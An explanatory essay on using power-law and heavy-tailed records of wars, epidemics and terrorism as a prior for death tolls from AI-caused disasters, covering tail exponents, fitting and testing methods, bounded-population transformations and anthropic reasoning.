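# Power laws and heavy-tailed disaster records as a prior for AI-caused mass-casualty events

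## What it means to expect AI disasters to follow a power law

Most wars, epidemics and accidents kill far fewer people than the worst of their kind, and a few events account for most of the deaths. Statisticians often describe such records with a power law, a curve on which every tenfold rise in size cuts the number of events by the same factor. Some people use that curve as their starting estimate of how many people an AI-caused disaster might kill. Others think AI disasters won't follow this pattern, and that few will fall between small accidents and the death of nearly everyone.

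*The curve of AI death* is a short post by the pseudonymous Scrooge Mcduck, published between 2023 and 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk. It observes that the worst new plagues are disproportionately worse than the middling ones, and that financial disasters and deaths in human conflict are similarly uneven. It argues that some curve of this kind should therefore be the prior for AI deaths, whatever else a person believes about AI. A prior is the probability someone assigns before weighing the evidence specific to the case.

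Scrooge Mcduck added the caveats that a power law need not mean small death tolls, and that the curve for AI could plausibly be "spikier" than an ordinary one because events may start to move faster. The post argues against a near-binary forecast, in which self-driving cars kill a few people, hackers rob some others, and within a few years a coordinated strike kills all eight billion people at once. Scrooge Mcduck thinks this forecast is supported only by thought experiments in fuzzy terms, which are too weak to justify moving so far from the prior.

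This argument is about the burden of proof, and it is only as strong as the pattern it relies on. The post gives no data and no exponent, the number that determines how steeply the curve falls. Supplying an exponent requires defining a few terms first.

### Severity distributions and their tails

A severity distribution describes how common each size of disaster is among disasters of a given kind, with size usually measured in deaths. The most convenient way to write one is as a survival function, S(x), which is the probability that a disaster kills at least x people.

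Disaster death tolls have no typical size, so their average is a poor guide to how many people the next disaster will kill. Human heights do have a typical size, and the average is a fair guide to the height of the next man you meet. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, noted that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. He contrasted heights with the populations of American towns and cities, which vary widely as death tolls do, with the largest at least 150,000 times the smallest.

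Under a power law the survival function has the form

S(x) = (x / x₀)^(−β)

for every size x at or above some threshold x₀. The number β is the tail exponent. Multiplying the size by ten divides the survival function by 10^β, and it does so equally between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths and between 10 million and 100 million. On a plot with logarithmic axes the result is a straight line with slope −β. A smaller β means a shallower line and a heavier tail, with more of the probability at extreme sizes. The threshold is there because, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, pointed out, few real quantities obey a power law over their whole range. More often only the tail does.

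"Heavy-tailed" is a broader term than "power law" and covers any distribution whose tail falls more slowly than every exponential curve. Usage varies, and Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids the term as ambiguous and reserves "fat tails" for power laws and other extreme cases. The main heavy-tailed alternative to the power law is the lognormal, a distribution whose logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. A lognormal can closely match a power law over the range of sizes in a record, then fall much faster at larger sizes.

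The table below gives illustrative probabilities that a disaster which has already killed 1,000 people will reach larger death tolls. The lognormal has a median of 10 deaths, and one standard deviation multiplies the toll by about 32, a factor chosen so that the lognormal matches the first power law at 10,000 deaths.

| Deaths, at least | Power law, β = 0.6 | Power law, β = 1.6 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
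| 10,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 24 |
| 1 million | 1 in 63 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 10 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2,900 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 1.9 million |

The lognormal and the heavier power law make similar predictions at 100,000 deaths. In a record of fifty disasters, one predicts about two events of that size and the other about three, which is too small a difference to show which curve fits better. But at a billion deaths their predictions differ by a factor of nearly 500, so any extrapolation from recorded disasters to ones large enough to threaten human survival depends on which curve is chosen.

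Death tolls also cannot exceed the world population, whereas a power law has no upper bound. With β = 0.6 and a threshold of 1,000 deaths, a power law implies that about one disaster in 14,000 would kill more people than exist. This error is harmless for small tolls, but near the top of the range an analyst has to cut the curve off or bend it downward, and the choice of method affects the answer.

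### One tail, three exponents

The literature reports the heaviness of a tail in three different ways. Clauset and colleagues, like Newman, use α, the exponent of the density, which is the function whose area over a range of sizes gives the probability of that range. The density falls as x to the minus α. Adding it up from x to infinity gives the survival function, whose exponent β is smaller by one, so α = β + 1. Newman drew a million random numbers from a density with an exponent of 2.5 and showed that their survival function falls with an exponent of 1.5. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and excesses over high thresholds, uses a third parameter, ξ. For a power-law tail ξ = 1/β, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

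A record with β = 0.6 has α = 1.6 in the first tradition's notation and ξ = 1.67 in the second's. Among disasters above a given size, the share that are at least ten times that size is 10^(−β), or equivalently 10^(−(α−1)) or 10^(−1/ξ), which is about 25% for this record.

A reader who mistakes the published 1.6 for β will calculate 10^(−1.6) instead, which is 2.5%. In the table, the left power-law column uses the published number correctly, and the right one shows the result of this mistake. Because α is β plus one, the mistaken probability is too small by the same factor as the growth in size. The error is a factor of ten over one tenfold step and a factor of a million between 1,000 deaths and a billion, enough to make a serious risk look negligible. Mistaking ξ for β can make the probability either too low or too high. For β = 0.6 it gives 2.2% when the right answer is 25%, and for β =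 1.6, where ξ is 0.625, it gives 24% when the right answer is 2.5%.

What the LessWrong proposal implies also depends on the exponent, β. A curve with β = 0.1 is still a power law, but about a fifth of the disasters that kill at least 1,000 people would kill everyone. With β = 0.01 the share is 85%, which is effectively the near-binary forecast. Scrooge Mcduck asked only for "some sort of power law curve", which rules out very little without a value for β from historical records.

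### Why averages mislead

When β is 1 or less, a power law has an infinite mean. Sorting disasters into bands of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on shows why. With β = 0.6, each band holds about a quarter as many disasters as the band below it, but those disasters are ten times as deadly, so the band adds about two and a half times as much to the mean. The additions keep growing, so their sum has no limit. At β = 1, every band adds the same amount, and the sum still has no limit. The additions shrink only when β exceeds 1. At β = 1.6, each band adds about a quarter as much as the band below it, and the mean is finite.

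In the other notations, the mean is infinite when α is 2 or less, or when ξ is 1 or more. Clauset and colleagues say α usually lies between 2 and 3, with occasional exceptions, so the typical power law in science has a finite mean. A record of deaths with β = 0.6 would be an exception.

The true mean is always finite, because a disaster can't kill more people than there are, but it is still hard to estimate from past disasters. If the β = 0.6 curve is cut off at eight billion deaths, the median death toll for disasters above the 1,000 threshold is about 3,200, and the mean is about 860,000. More than half of that mean comes from disasters that kill over a billion people. Only about one disaster in 5,600 is that large, so a record of 100 disasters has less than a 2% chance of containing one.

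The average of such a record therefore usually falls far short of the true mean, then jumps when a very large disaster occurs. An average height settles as data accumulate, but here, well below the upper bound, a record ten times as long will typically have an average nearly five times as high. This curve would usually produce a long run without a very large disaster, so such a run is weak evidence that the tail is light. Analysts who work with tails this heavy estimate the exponent and reason from the curve, because the raw average mostly reflects whether the record happens to include the largest possible disasters.

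### How often, and how bad

Everything so far concerns severity, meaning how bad a disaster is once it has passed the threshold. Frequency, the number of disasters that pass the threshold in a given period, is separate, and we can't get it for AI from a curve based on wars or plagues. The expected number of disasters of at least a given size in that period is the frequency multiplied by the probability that a disaster past the threshold reaches that size.

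Suppose AI causes one disaster with at least 1,000 deaths every ten years, and β is 0.6. A disaster with at least a million deaths then happens about once in 630 years. If AI instead causes ten disasters that deadly every year, the same β implies a million-death disaster about every six years. Two people can therefore agree on the shape of the tail and still disagree a hundredfold about how often million-death disasters will happen. Scrooge McDuck's prediction markets cover the probability of an AI disaster of each size before a fixed year, so each price combines the overall frequency of disasters with the shape of the tail.

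The same arithmetic can also turn a belief about extinction into a forecast of smaller catastrophes. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 5%, and who accepts β = 0.6 up to the top of the range, should expect about 0.2 disasters per decade that kill at least a tenth of humanity, including extinctions. That forecast is grim but coherent. Mistaking α for β raises the figure to two per decade, which hardly anyone believes, and could easily lead someone to conclude that the 5% is wildly wrong. Even with the right exponent, many people who fear extinction from AI have to reject the curve, at least near its top, because they think a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and stops there is much less likely than one that kills everyone.

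### What counts as an AI-caused disaster

An estimate also needs a rule for which deaths to count. In the narrow sense, a disaster is AI-caused when the system's own conduct is the main cause. Scrooge Mcduck's Manifold market *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* uses this sense. The AI must have done something that most sensible people would call malicious, reckless or badly judged. Deaths do not count if the AI was correctly following the orders of a human with the authority to give them. Deaths from a single fault count together even if they build up over months, but unrelated disasters are counted separately. How deaths are grouped affects estimates of severity, because merging many small incidents into one event makes the tail look heavier.

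The broad sense adds disasters in which people use AI to do harm, or in which AI helps make something that later does harm. The border between the two senses is hard to draw. A user of the Manifold market asked whether a pandemic with more than 10 million deaths would count if a virology institute had used AI to design the pathogen. Scrooge Mcduck had not decided, but thought the case for counting it would be stronger the more the AI's contribution explained how infectious and virulent the pathogen was. The case would be weaker if the staff had made an obvious blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record.

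The broad sense includes more events, so it raises the frequency. It also changes which historical records are relevant. A pathogen that a terrorist designs with the help of AI still has to spread from person to person, so past pandemics are direct evidence about how far it could spread. An AI system that acts against its operators on its own has no close historical precedent, so the argument from history has to rely on looser analogies.

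### Three questions for the prior

Disasters may follow a power law, or their records may only resemble one over the sizes observed so far. Clauset and colleagues caution that an analyst can rarely be certain of a power law, and that the most the data can show is consistency with one. The distinction hardly matters for events that kill 10,000 people, but it can matter more than everything else in the calculation for events that kill a billion.

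*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI. A reference class is a set of past events used to estimate the chance of a new one. By some accounts, reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast, even when they feel unintuitive. Freitas-Groff also accepts that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented, which leaves open how much weight any class of past events deserves, and so how far a pattern in wars and plagues carries over to AI.

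Deaths from AI disasters might be more concentrated at the extremes than deaths from past disasters. A Manifold user asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will very probably cause human extinction, why the number of deaths should cluster at the two ends of the range, and which parameter in his model makes AI pass suddenly from killing no one to killing everyone. Under this near-binary forecast, the survival function drops steeply among small accidents and then stays almost flat from thousands of deaths to billions, so nearly every disaster that kills thousands goes on to kill billions. Most past disasters stopped somewhere in between, because epidemics burn out and armies run short of men and money. Anyone who defends the near-binary forecast has to explain why nothing comparable would stop an AI disaster partway.

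## How to fit a tail to disaster data and test it against other curves

To estimate β from disaster records, an analyst decides what to count, chooses the threshold above which the power law should hold, estimates the exponent, and then checks whether another curve fits as well. The standard procedure, set out by Clauset and colleagues, works well on samples of thousands, but disaster records usually hold a few dozen or a few hundred large events. Anyone studying extinction also has to extrapolate the fitted curve well beyond the largest of them.

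### What to count

An analyst can count deaths as historians report them, or convert each toll to a share of the people alive at the time. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, did both for 565 conflicts of the past 2,000 years. In raw deaths, the Second World War is the largest, with about 73 million, compared with an estimated 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. But the world had only about 240 million people at the time of the rebellion. Scaled to the 2015 population, its toll would be 390 million, against 228 million for the Second World War.

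Counting raw deaths assumes that a disaster's toll doesn't depend on how many people are alive, which is more plausible for a factory explosion than for a plague. If we instead count the share of the world's population killed, we assume that tolls grow in proportion to population, so the An Lushan rebellion would have killed thirty times as many people in 2015. That is doubtful for a war inside one country, and Cirillo and Taleb warn that this scaling inflates old conflicts and can make violence seem to have declined. Shares are convenient for questions about extinction because they cannot exceed 100%. In this record the choice hardly affects the exponent β, which is 0.67 for raw deaths and 0.63 for shares, a difference smaller than either standard error.

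The analyst also has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. Historians group decades of fighting under names such as the Mongol conquests, which creates very large events that may not have been single wars. Cirillo and Taleb considered cutting long conflicts into 25-year pieces, but saw no good reason to choose 25 years over another length, such as 17.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low lets in events that don't follow the power law, which distort β, while one that is too high discards good data and increases the error. Clauset and colleagues try each possible threshold. They fit β to the events above it, then measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the survival function of the data and that of the fitted curve. They choose the threshold with the smallest distance. In their simulations, the estimate of β quickly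 became less accurate when they set the threshold below its true value, but only slowly when they set it above, so it is safer to set the threshold somewhat too high than too low.

The method needs a lot of data to locate the threshold. In a deliberately difficult test, it did this well only with about 1,000 observations above the threshold, which is more than most records of deadly disasters contain. For wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the warring countries, Clauset and colleagues estimated the threshold at 2.1 with an uncertainty of 3.5. The uncertainty is larger than the estimate, so the data barely constrain where the tail begins. A careful analyst therefore reports β for a range of thresholds and looks for a part of that range where β stays steady.

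Missing records are another reason to set the threshold high. Historians rarely recorded the small conflicts of the fifth century, and a list that omits small events makes large ones look more common than they were. Cirillo and Taleb left out conflicts with fewer than 3,000 deaths partly for this reason, and fitted the tail of raw deaths only above 25,000.

### Estimating the exponent

For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ, all at or above the threshold x₀, the estimate is

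β = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x₀)

with a standard error of about β/√n. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of β under which the observed sizes would have been most probable. The formula works because, under a power law, the logarithm of an event's size relative to the threshold averages 1/β. The analyst takes that average from the data and turns it upside down. Left the right way up, it is the Hill estimator of ξ, which extreme value theorists use. A Hill plot shows how the estimate changes as the analyst includes more or fewer of the largest events.

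Suppose five disasters killed 1,200, 2,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 400,000 people, and the threshold is 1,000. The natural logarithms of the ratios of each toll to the threshold add up to 11.88, so β is 5/11.88, or 0.42, with a standard error of 0.19. If historians had missed a zero and the worst disaster really killed four million, the average toll would rise ninefold, from about 88,000 to 808,000, but β would only fall to 0.35.

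This tolerance matters because the largest tolls are often among the least certain. The figure for An Lushan could be ten times too high, since it rests on tax censuses that may have missed people because the rebellion left fewer officials to count them. Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold in each of 100,000 trials, and β stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. Errors that affect all the large events in the same direction would distort the estimate more than random ones.

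Small samples also tend to make the tail look too thin. With a fixed threshold, the estimate of β is on average too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), which makes it 25% too high for five events and 2% too high for 51. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 events for a reliable estimate of the exponent. That estimate assumes the tail is a power law, which 50 events are seldom enough to show.

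### Why a straight line proves little

Many published exponents come from an older method, in which the analyst plots the data on logarithmic axes, sees a roughly straight line, fits it by least squares and reads off the slope. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 random numbers drawn from a power law with β = 1.5. Fitting a line to a histogram gave an estimate of 0.39, with a reported standard error of 0.05. Fitting a line to the survival function gave 1.48, but the reported standard error was only 0.004, so the true value lay five standard errors away. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50 ± 0.02. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, also found the graphical method biased and maximum likelihood far more robust.

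The reported errors from a least-squares fit are wrong because the method assumes independent noise at each point. Neighbouring points on a survival function count almost all the same events, so their errors are correlated. The fitted line also doesn't have to equal 1 at the threshold, though a survival function must.

Even a correct slope doesn't show that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above the same threshold, and all three plots looked roughly straight. A straight plot is therefore only weak evidence for a power law, although a clear bend is good evidence against one. The exponential has no heavy tail, so someone who judged by eye could infer a risk of enormous events where there is almost none. A high r², the usual measure of how well a line fits, doesn't rule out this mistake,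 because the wrong curve can also account for a large share of the variation.

### Testing the fit against other curves

A better test compares the real record's fit with the fits a true power law would produce by chance. The analyst simulates a few thousand records of the same length from the fitted curve, fits a new power law to each, and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each record and its new curve. The p-value is the share of simulated records that fit worse than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The refitting is essential because the original curve was fitted to the real data, so the comparison is fair only if each simulated record also gets its own fitted curve.

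Clauset and colleagues tested how well a power law fit 24 data sets, ranging from city populations to solar flares, and 17 passed. Passing means little in small samples, because the samples they drew from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed too when they had 100 or fewer observations.

The next step is to compare the power law directly with other curves. The likelihood ratio test shows which of two fitted curves makes the observed sizes more probable, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. When the other curve is a lognormal, the result is usually inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for only one of their 24 data sets, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law fitted those badly too. Wars and terrorist attacks were among the undecided cases. Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism that would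 favour one curve over the other, which for disasters means turning to theories of why wars escalate or epidemics spread.

Another curve to test is a power law with a cut-off, which multiplies the density by e^(−λx). This hardly affects sizes well below 1/λ but makes those well above it much rarer. Setting λ to zero gives the plain power law, so the version with a cut-off always fits at least as well, and the test has to allow for that. The cut-off version was clearly better for almost a dozen of the data sets, including earthquakes, forest fires and solar flares. We should expect some cut-off for death tolls because they can't exceed the world population. But λ is hard to estimate when the largest recorded event is far below 1/λ.

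Extreme value theory offers a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. If w is the amount by which an event exceeds the threshold, its survival function is

S(w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with β = 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum size. An analyst who fits this curve doesn't have to assume a heavy tail in advance. A theorem supports the choice: for a wide class of distributions, the excesses above a high enough threshold come close to this form. Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, compares it to the better-known theorem that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. The theorem doesn't specify how high is high enough, and a short record may have few events left above a suitable threshold.

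### How error grows with extrapolation

Suppose a record of 51 wars gives β = 0.53, with a standard error of 0.53/√51, or 0.07. The chance that a war of at least a given size reaches 494 times that size is then 494^(−0.53), or about 3.7%. Multiplying 16 million deaths by 494 gives roughly everyone alive. The chance is 2.4% if β is one standard error higher and 5.8% if it is one standard error lower. Two standard errors widen the range to between 1.6% and 8.9%.

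The uncertainty grows with the distance extrapolated. One standard error changes the answer by a factor of 1.2 over a tenfold step, 1.5 over a step of 494, and 2.6 over a millionfold step. These factors are modest, but they hold only if the power law is the right curve, so they can give a false sense of precision.

Roodman shows how much that assumption can matter. He used 373 magnetic storms from 1957 to 2014 to estimate the risk of a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, which some people fear could cause long blackouts today. The largest storm in his data, in 1989, reached 589 nanoteslas, and researchers put the Carrington event at about 850. A power law gave a 17.6% chance of another such storm per decade, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.4% to 31.8%. The generalized Pareto distribution gave 0.33%, with an interval from 0.0% to 4.0%.

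The two intervals don't overlap, although both curves are fitted to the same storms. Roodman (2017), in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”*, later found that his method relied on large-sample theory that fails when extreme events are few. His corrected estimate was 0.70% per decade, and the interval widened to 0.0% to 11.6%. Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, modelled the time between storms instead and estimated 0.46% to 1.88%.

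Even after the correction, the power law's estimate is 25 times as high as the other, though the Carrington event is only 1.4 times as strong as the largest storm in the data. Going from the death toll of the Second World War to eight billion deaths means extrapolating much further, by a factor of 110. Roodman had good reason to prefer the lower estimate, because his plot bends visibly downward among the strongest storms, which the power law doesn't fit. But the comparison doesn't show that power laws always exaggerate, since a record of wars or epidemics may not bend in the same way. The lower estimate of 0.70% per decade also has a weakness, because it implies only about a 13% chance of a Carrington event in the past 200 years, and one did happen.

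When the data can't separate two curves, the analyst still has to give one number. The usual rule is to average the curves' estimates, weighting each by the probability that its curve is right. In the earlier comparison, a disaster that had killed 1,000 people had a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching a billion deaths under one power law and a 1 in 1.9 million chance under the lognormal. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 8,000. With only 10% weight on the power law, it is about 1 in 39,000, still far above the lognormal's figure.

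Some forecasters use a median or geometric mean instead, because one badly chosen curve can dominate this average. With equal weights, the geometric mean here is about 1 in 87,000. These methods are reasonable for limiting the influence of a curve included without much thought, but they work poorly when a heavy tail has a serious chance of being real, since most of the risk would then come from that possibility.

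### Allowing for the size of the population

Under a plain power law, a disaster that kills 800 million people is as likely to reach eight billion deaths as one that kills eight billion is to reach 80 billion, which is impossible because it exceeds the world's population. The true tail probably gets thinner before deaths reach the whole population, instead of staying straight and then dropping at once, for instance because the remaining people would be more scattered and harder to reach. This is a good argument against the plain power law near the top of the range, but it doesn't show where the thinning begins, which could be anywhere from a few per cent of humanity to nearly all of it.

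Cirillo and Taleb deal with the bound by stretching the scale. If L is the threshold, H is the world population and Y is the death toll, they calculate

Z = L − H ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

and call Z the dual of Y. When Y is a small part of H, the two are almost equal. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit. The analyst can then fit an unbounded curve to Z, where it makes sense, and convert the results back to deaths. For tolls within the range of the record the change is slight. In the war data, measured as shares of the population, β is 0.63 with or without it.

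The change is large near the top of the scale. With a world population of eight billion and β = 0.53, a plain power law gives a disaster that has killed 10% of people a 10^(−0.53) chance, about 30%, of killing at least ten times as many, which would be everyone. On the dual scale, with L small enough to ignore, 10% of humanity corresponds to 0.105 times H, and a disaster that leaves 5,000 survivors corresponds to H × ln(1,600,000), or 14.3 times H. The second value is 136 times the first, so the chance that the disaster leaves 5,000 or fewer survivors is 136^(−0.53), about 7%.

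| A disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity goes on to kill at least | Plain power law | With the dual transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 43% | 37% |
| 90% | 31% | 20% |
| All but 1 million | 30% | 9% |
| All but 5,000 | 30% | 7% |
| Everyone | 30% | 0% |

The zero in the last row comes from the formula, not from evidence about the world. Halving the number of survivors always adds the same amount to Z, whether from eight billion to four billion or from 10,000 to 5,000, so killing the last person would require an infinite Z. This is plausible for a hazard that strikes people more or less at random, but less so if a few thousand scattered survivors could not sustain themselves or if something were deliberately hunting them.

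Past events provide almost no evidence about whether this way of bending the curve is better than another. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, no conflict has killed more than about 19% of the world population, and at that level Z is only 11% larger than Y. The 7% is best read as an example of how much a gradual bend can change the result, and the 30% as the result without a bend.

The same transformation gives a finite average for a tail whose fitted mean is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb call it the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data. For a power law on the dual scale above L, it is

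L + (H − L) · e^c · c^β · Γ(1 − β, c), with c = L/H

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, available in most statistical software. The earlier example with β = 0.6 and a threshold of 1,000 deaths had a mean of about 860,000 when cut off at eight billion. Its shadow mean is about 1.3 million. The difference arises because a cut-off discards the probability above the bound, while the transformation moves it to tolls below the bound.

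For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the 2015 population, Cirillo and Taleb found a recorded average of 17.7 million deaths and a shadow mean of 36.9 million. Raising H from 7.2 billion to nine billion increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), they applied the method to epidemics and found a shadow mean about 1.5 times the recorded average. The shadow means depend heavily on disasters larger than any in the data, so uncertainty about how the curve bends makes them uncertain too.

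### The extinctions missing from the record

No record that living people can examine contains a human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history look safer than it was. In their simplest example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of the possible histories, 50% contain no catastrophe, 5% contain one that people survive, and 45% end with nobody left to keep records. Among the histories with survivors, only 5 in 55, or 9%, contain the catastrophe. Using 9% as the chance of catastrophe would underestimate the true 50% by a factor of 5.5.

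The factor grows as survival becomes less likely. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They focus mainly on natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose rates scientists infer from traces on Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this conclusion. He agrees that the histories with survivors contain too few catastrophes, but points out that long survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. In his version of the example, each of n generations faces a chance P of a supereruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. The probability of a history with k eruptions, all survived, is proportional to

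P^k (1 − P)^(n − k) Q^k

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect the estimated rate. The rest is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, and for a long record the best estimate is the observed frequency.

The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whatever happened here. She can clearly treat our survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that a person on Earth with the same information should reach the same estimate. His reply is persuasive for records as long as the geological one, because it is hard to see why two observers who know the same facts should disagree about the rate of eruptions.

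The dispute matters less for the severity of wars and epidemics, because those records are too short to test the top of the curve. If every conflict on Cirillo and Taleb's list had carried a 1 in 200 chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 6% chance of surviving all 565. Under a plain power law with β = 0.6, a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of killing everyone, so a list of that length would almost never include such an event.

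*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses many thousands of years of human survival to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. It excludes nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change because our ancestors did not face them. Our ancestors did not face AI either, so humanity's long survival can't show that an AI disaster would leave survivors.

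## What the records of wars and terrorist attacks show

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson collected data on what he called deadly quarrels. He argued that the wars of 1820 to 1945 broke out at random, with the same chance of a new war every year, and that their sizes followed a power law, a pattern political scientists now call Richardson's law. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that under this law, a single function gives the likelihood of minor and catastrophic wars alike, so no statistical boundary separates them.

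### Richardson's law on modern data

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both rules on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, building on Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts battle deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000. Battle deaths exclude most civilians, so the Second World War is listed with 16.6 million deaths, compared with 73 million in Cirillo and Taleb's list.

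Clauset found that the power law begins at 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 wars in the tail. He estimated α at 1.53 ± 0.07, so β is 0.53. This means that about 30% of the wars above any given size in the tail should be at least ten times that size. The fit passed the simulation test with a p-value of 0.78, well above the usual cut-off of 0.1. The gaps between wars also passed, but narrowly, with a p-value of 0.13.

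The two rules together give the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, a century would have about 52 wars, and roughly 28 of them would pass the threshold. Under the fitted curve, each of the 28 has a 1.6% chance of reaching 16.6 million battle deaths. That makes 0.46 such wars per century on average, or a 37% chance of at least one. Clauset's own figure is 43%, which is higher because he averaged over many resampled versions of the record, and the versions with heavier tails raise the average.

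Between 1823 and 2003 the world's population, number of states and weapons all changed enormously, yet Clauset could not distinguish the record of wars from the output of a stationary process, one whose rules never change. He calls this a mystery and raises coincidence as one possible explanation. Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, and the two changes may have cancelled out, in which case the stability could end at any time.

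### Why the long peace is weak evidence

Large wars have been rarer since 1945, a pattern that historians call the long peace. Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, such a war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, only five began, or one every 12.8 years.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the long peace, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years or more. The violent period from 1914 to 1939, with its ten large wars, was less typical, but 11% of the simulations contained a comparable period. Clauset then extended the post-war pattern into the future and found it would have to last about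 another 100 years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner.

The danger may still have changed, because a test that needs another century of peace to detect a change will miss most real changes. Clauset says only that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. There are also good reasons to think that trade, alliances and democracy have made wars between states less likely. A forecaster who accepts them can assume a lower frequency of wars, but the record gives little help in deciding how much lower.

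Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their list of 565 conflicts, which includes civil wars, civilian deaths and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Conflicts with at least five million deaths were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 60 years is about 52%. Over the past 500 years, for which the list is more reliable, they found no trend in the number of large wars.

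### Other lists of wars

Cirillo and Taleb's β of 0.67 for raw deaths is higher than Clauset's 0.53, which means a slightly thinner tail. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted three more lists. They found a β of 0.54 for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) list of conflicts from 1946 to 2008, 0.63 for a broader Correlates of War list that includes civil and colonial wars, and 0.64 for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of battle deaths from 1989 to 2014.

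The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the lists share many of the same wars. The lists also differ in what counts as an entry. PRIO estimates deaths separately for each year of a conflict, so most of the 1,957 entries that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti fitted are probably years of fighting rather than whole wars. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti also estimated exponents without checking whether a lognormal would fit the data as well.

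That omission is common. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin gathered six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths. The estimates of β ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.60. Only two of the seven compared the power law with other curves, and neither found a clear reason to prefer it. Some researchers choose the power law on theoretical grounds instead. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) studies the deaths in individual events within two wars, and adopts a power law because a model of fighters who form groups and break up again predicts one. It explicitly leaves aside whether another curve would fit better.

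The range of exponents is narrow by the standards of this literature, but it matters for extrapolation. The chance that a war at least as deadly as the Second World War would cause at least eight billion battle deaths is 1% if β is 0.74 and 12% if β is 0.35.

### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism has a much thinner tail. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. It found an α of 2.4 ± 0.1 for attacks with more than ten deaths, so β is 1.4. At that value the mean is finite, and only about 4% of attacks above a given size are at least ten times that size.

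"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) tests whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 fit the same pattern as other terrorist attacks. They killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. Clauset and Woodard removed them from the data, resampled the remaining attacks many times, and fitted a distribution to the deadliest attacks in each sample. They then used each fit to estimate the chance that a record of that length would include at least one attack as deadly as 11 September. The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, so an attack of that size was not an outlier. The conclusion also held when they used only data up to 1998, and when they allowed for the type of weapon or the wealth of the country attacked. They could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which fitted about as well as the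 power law.

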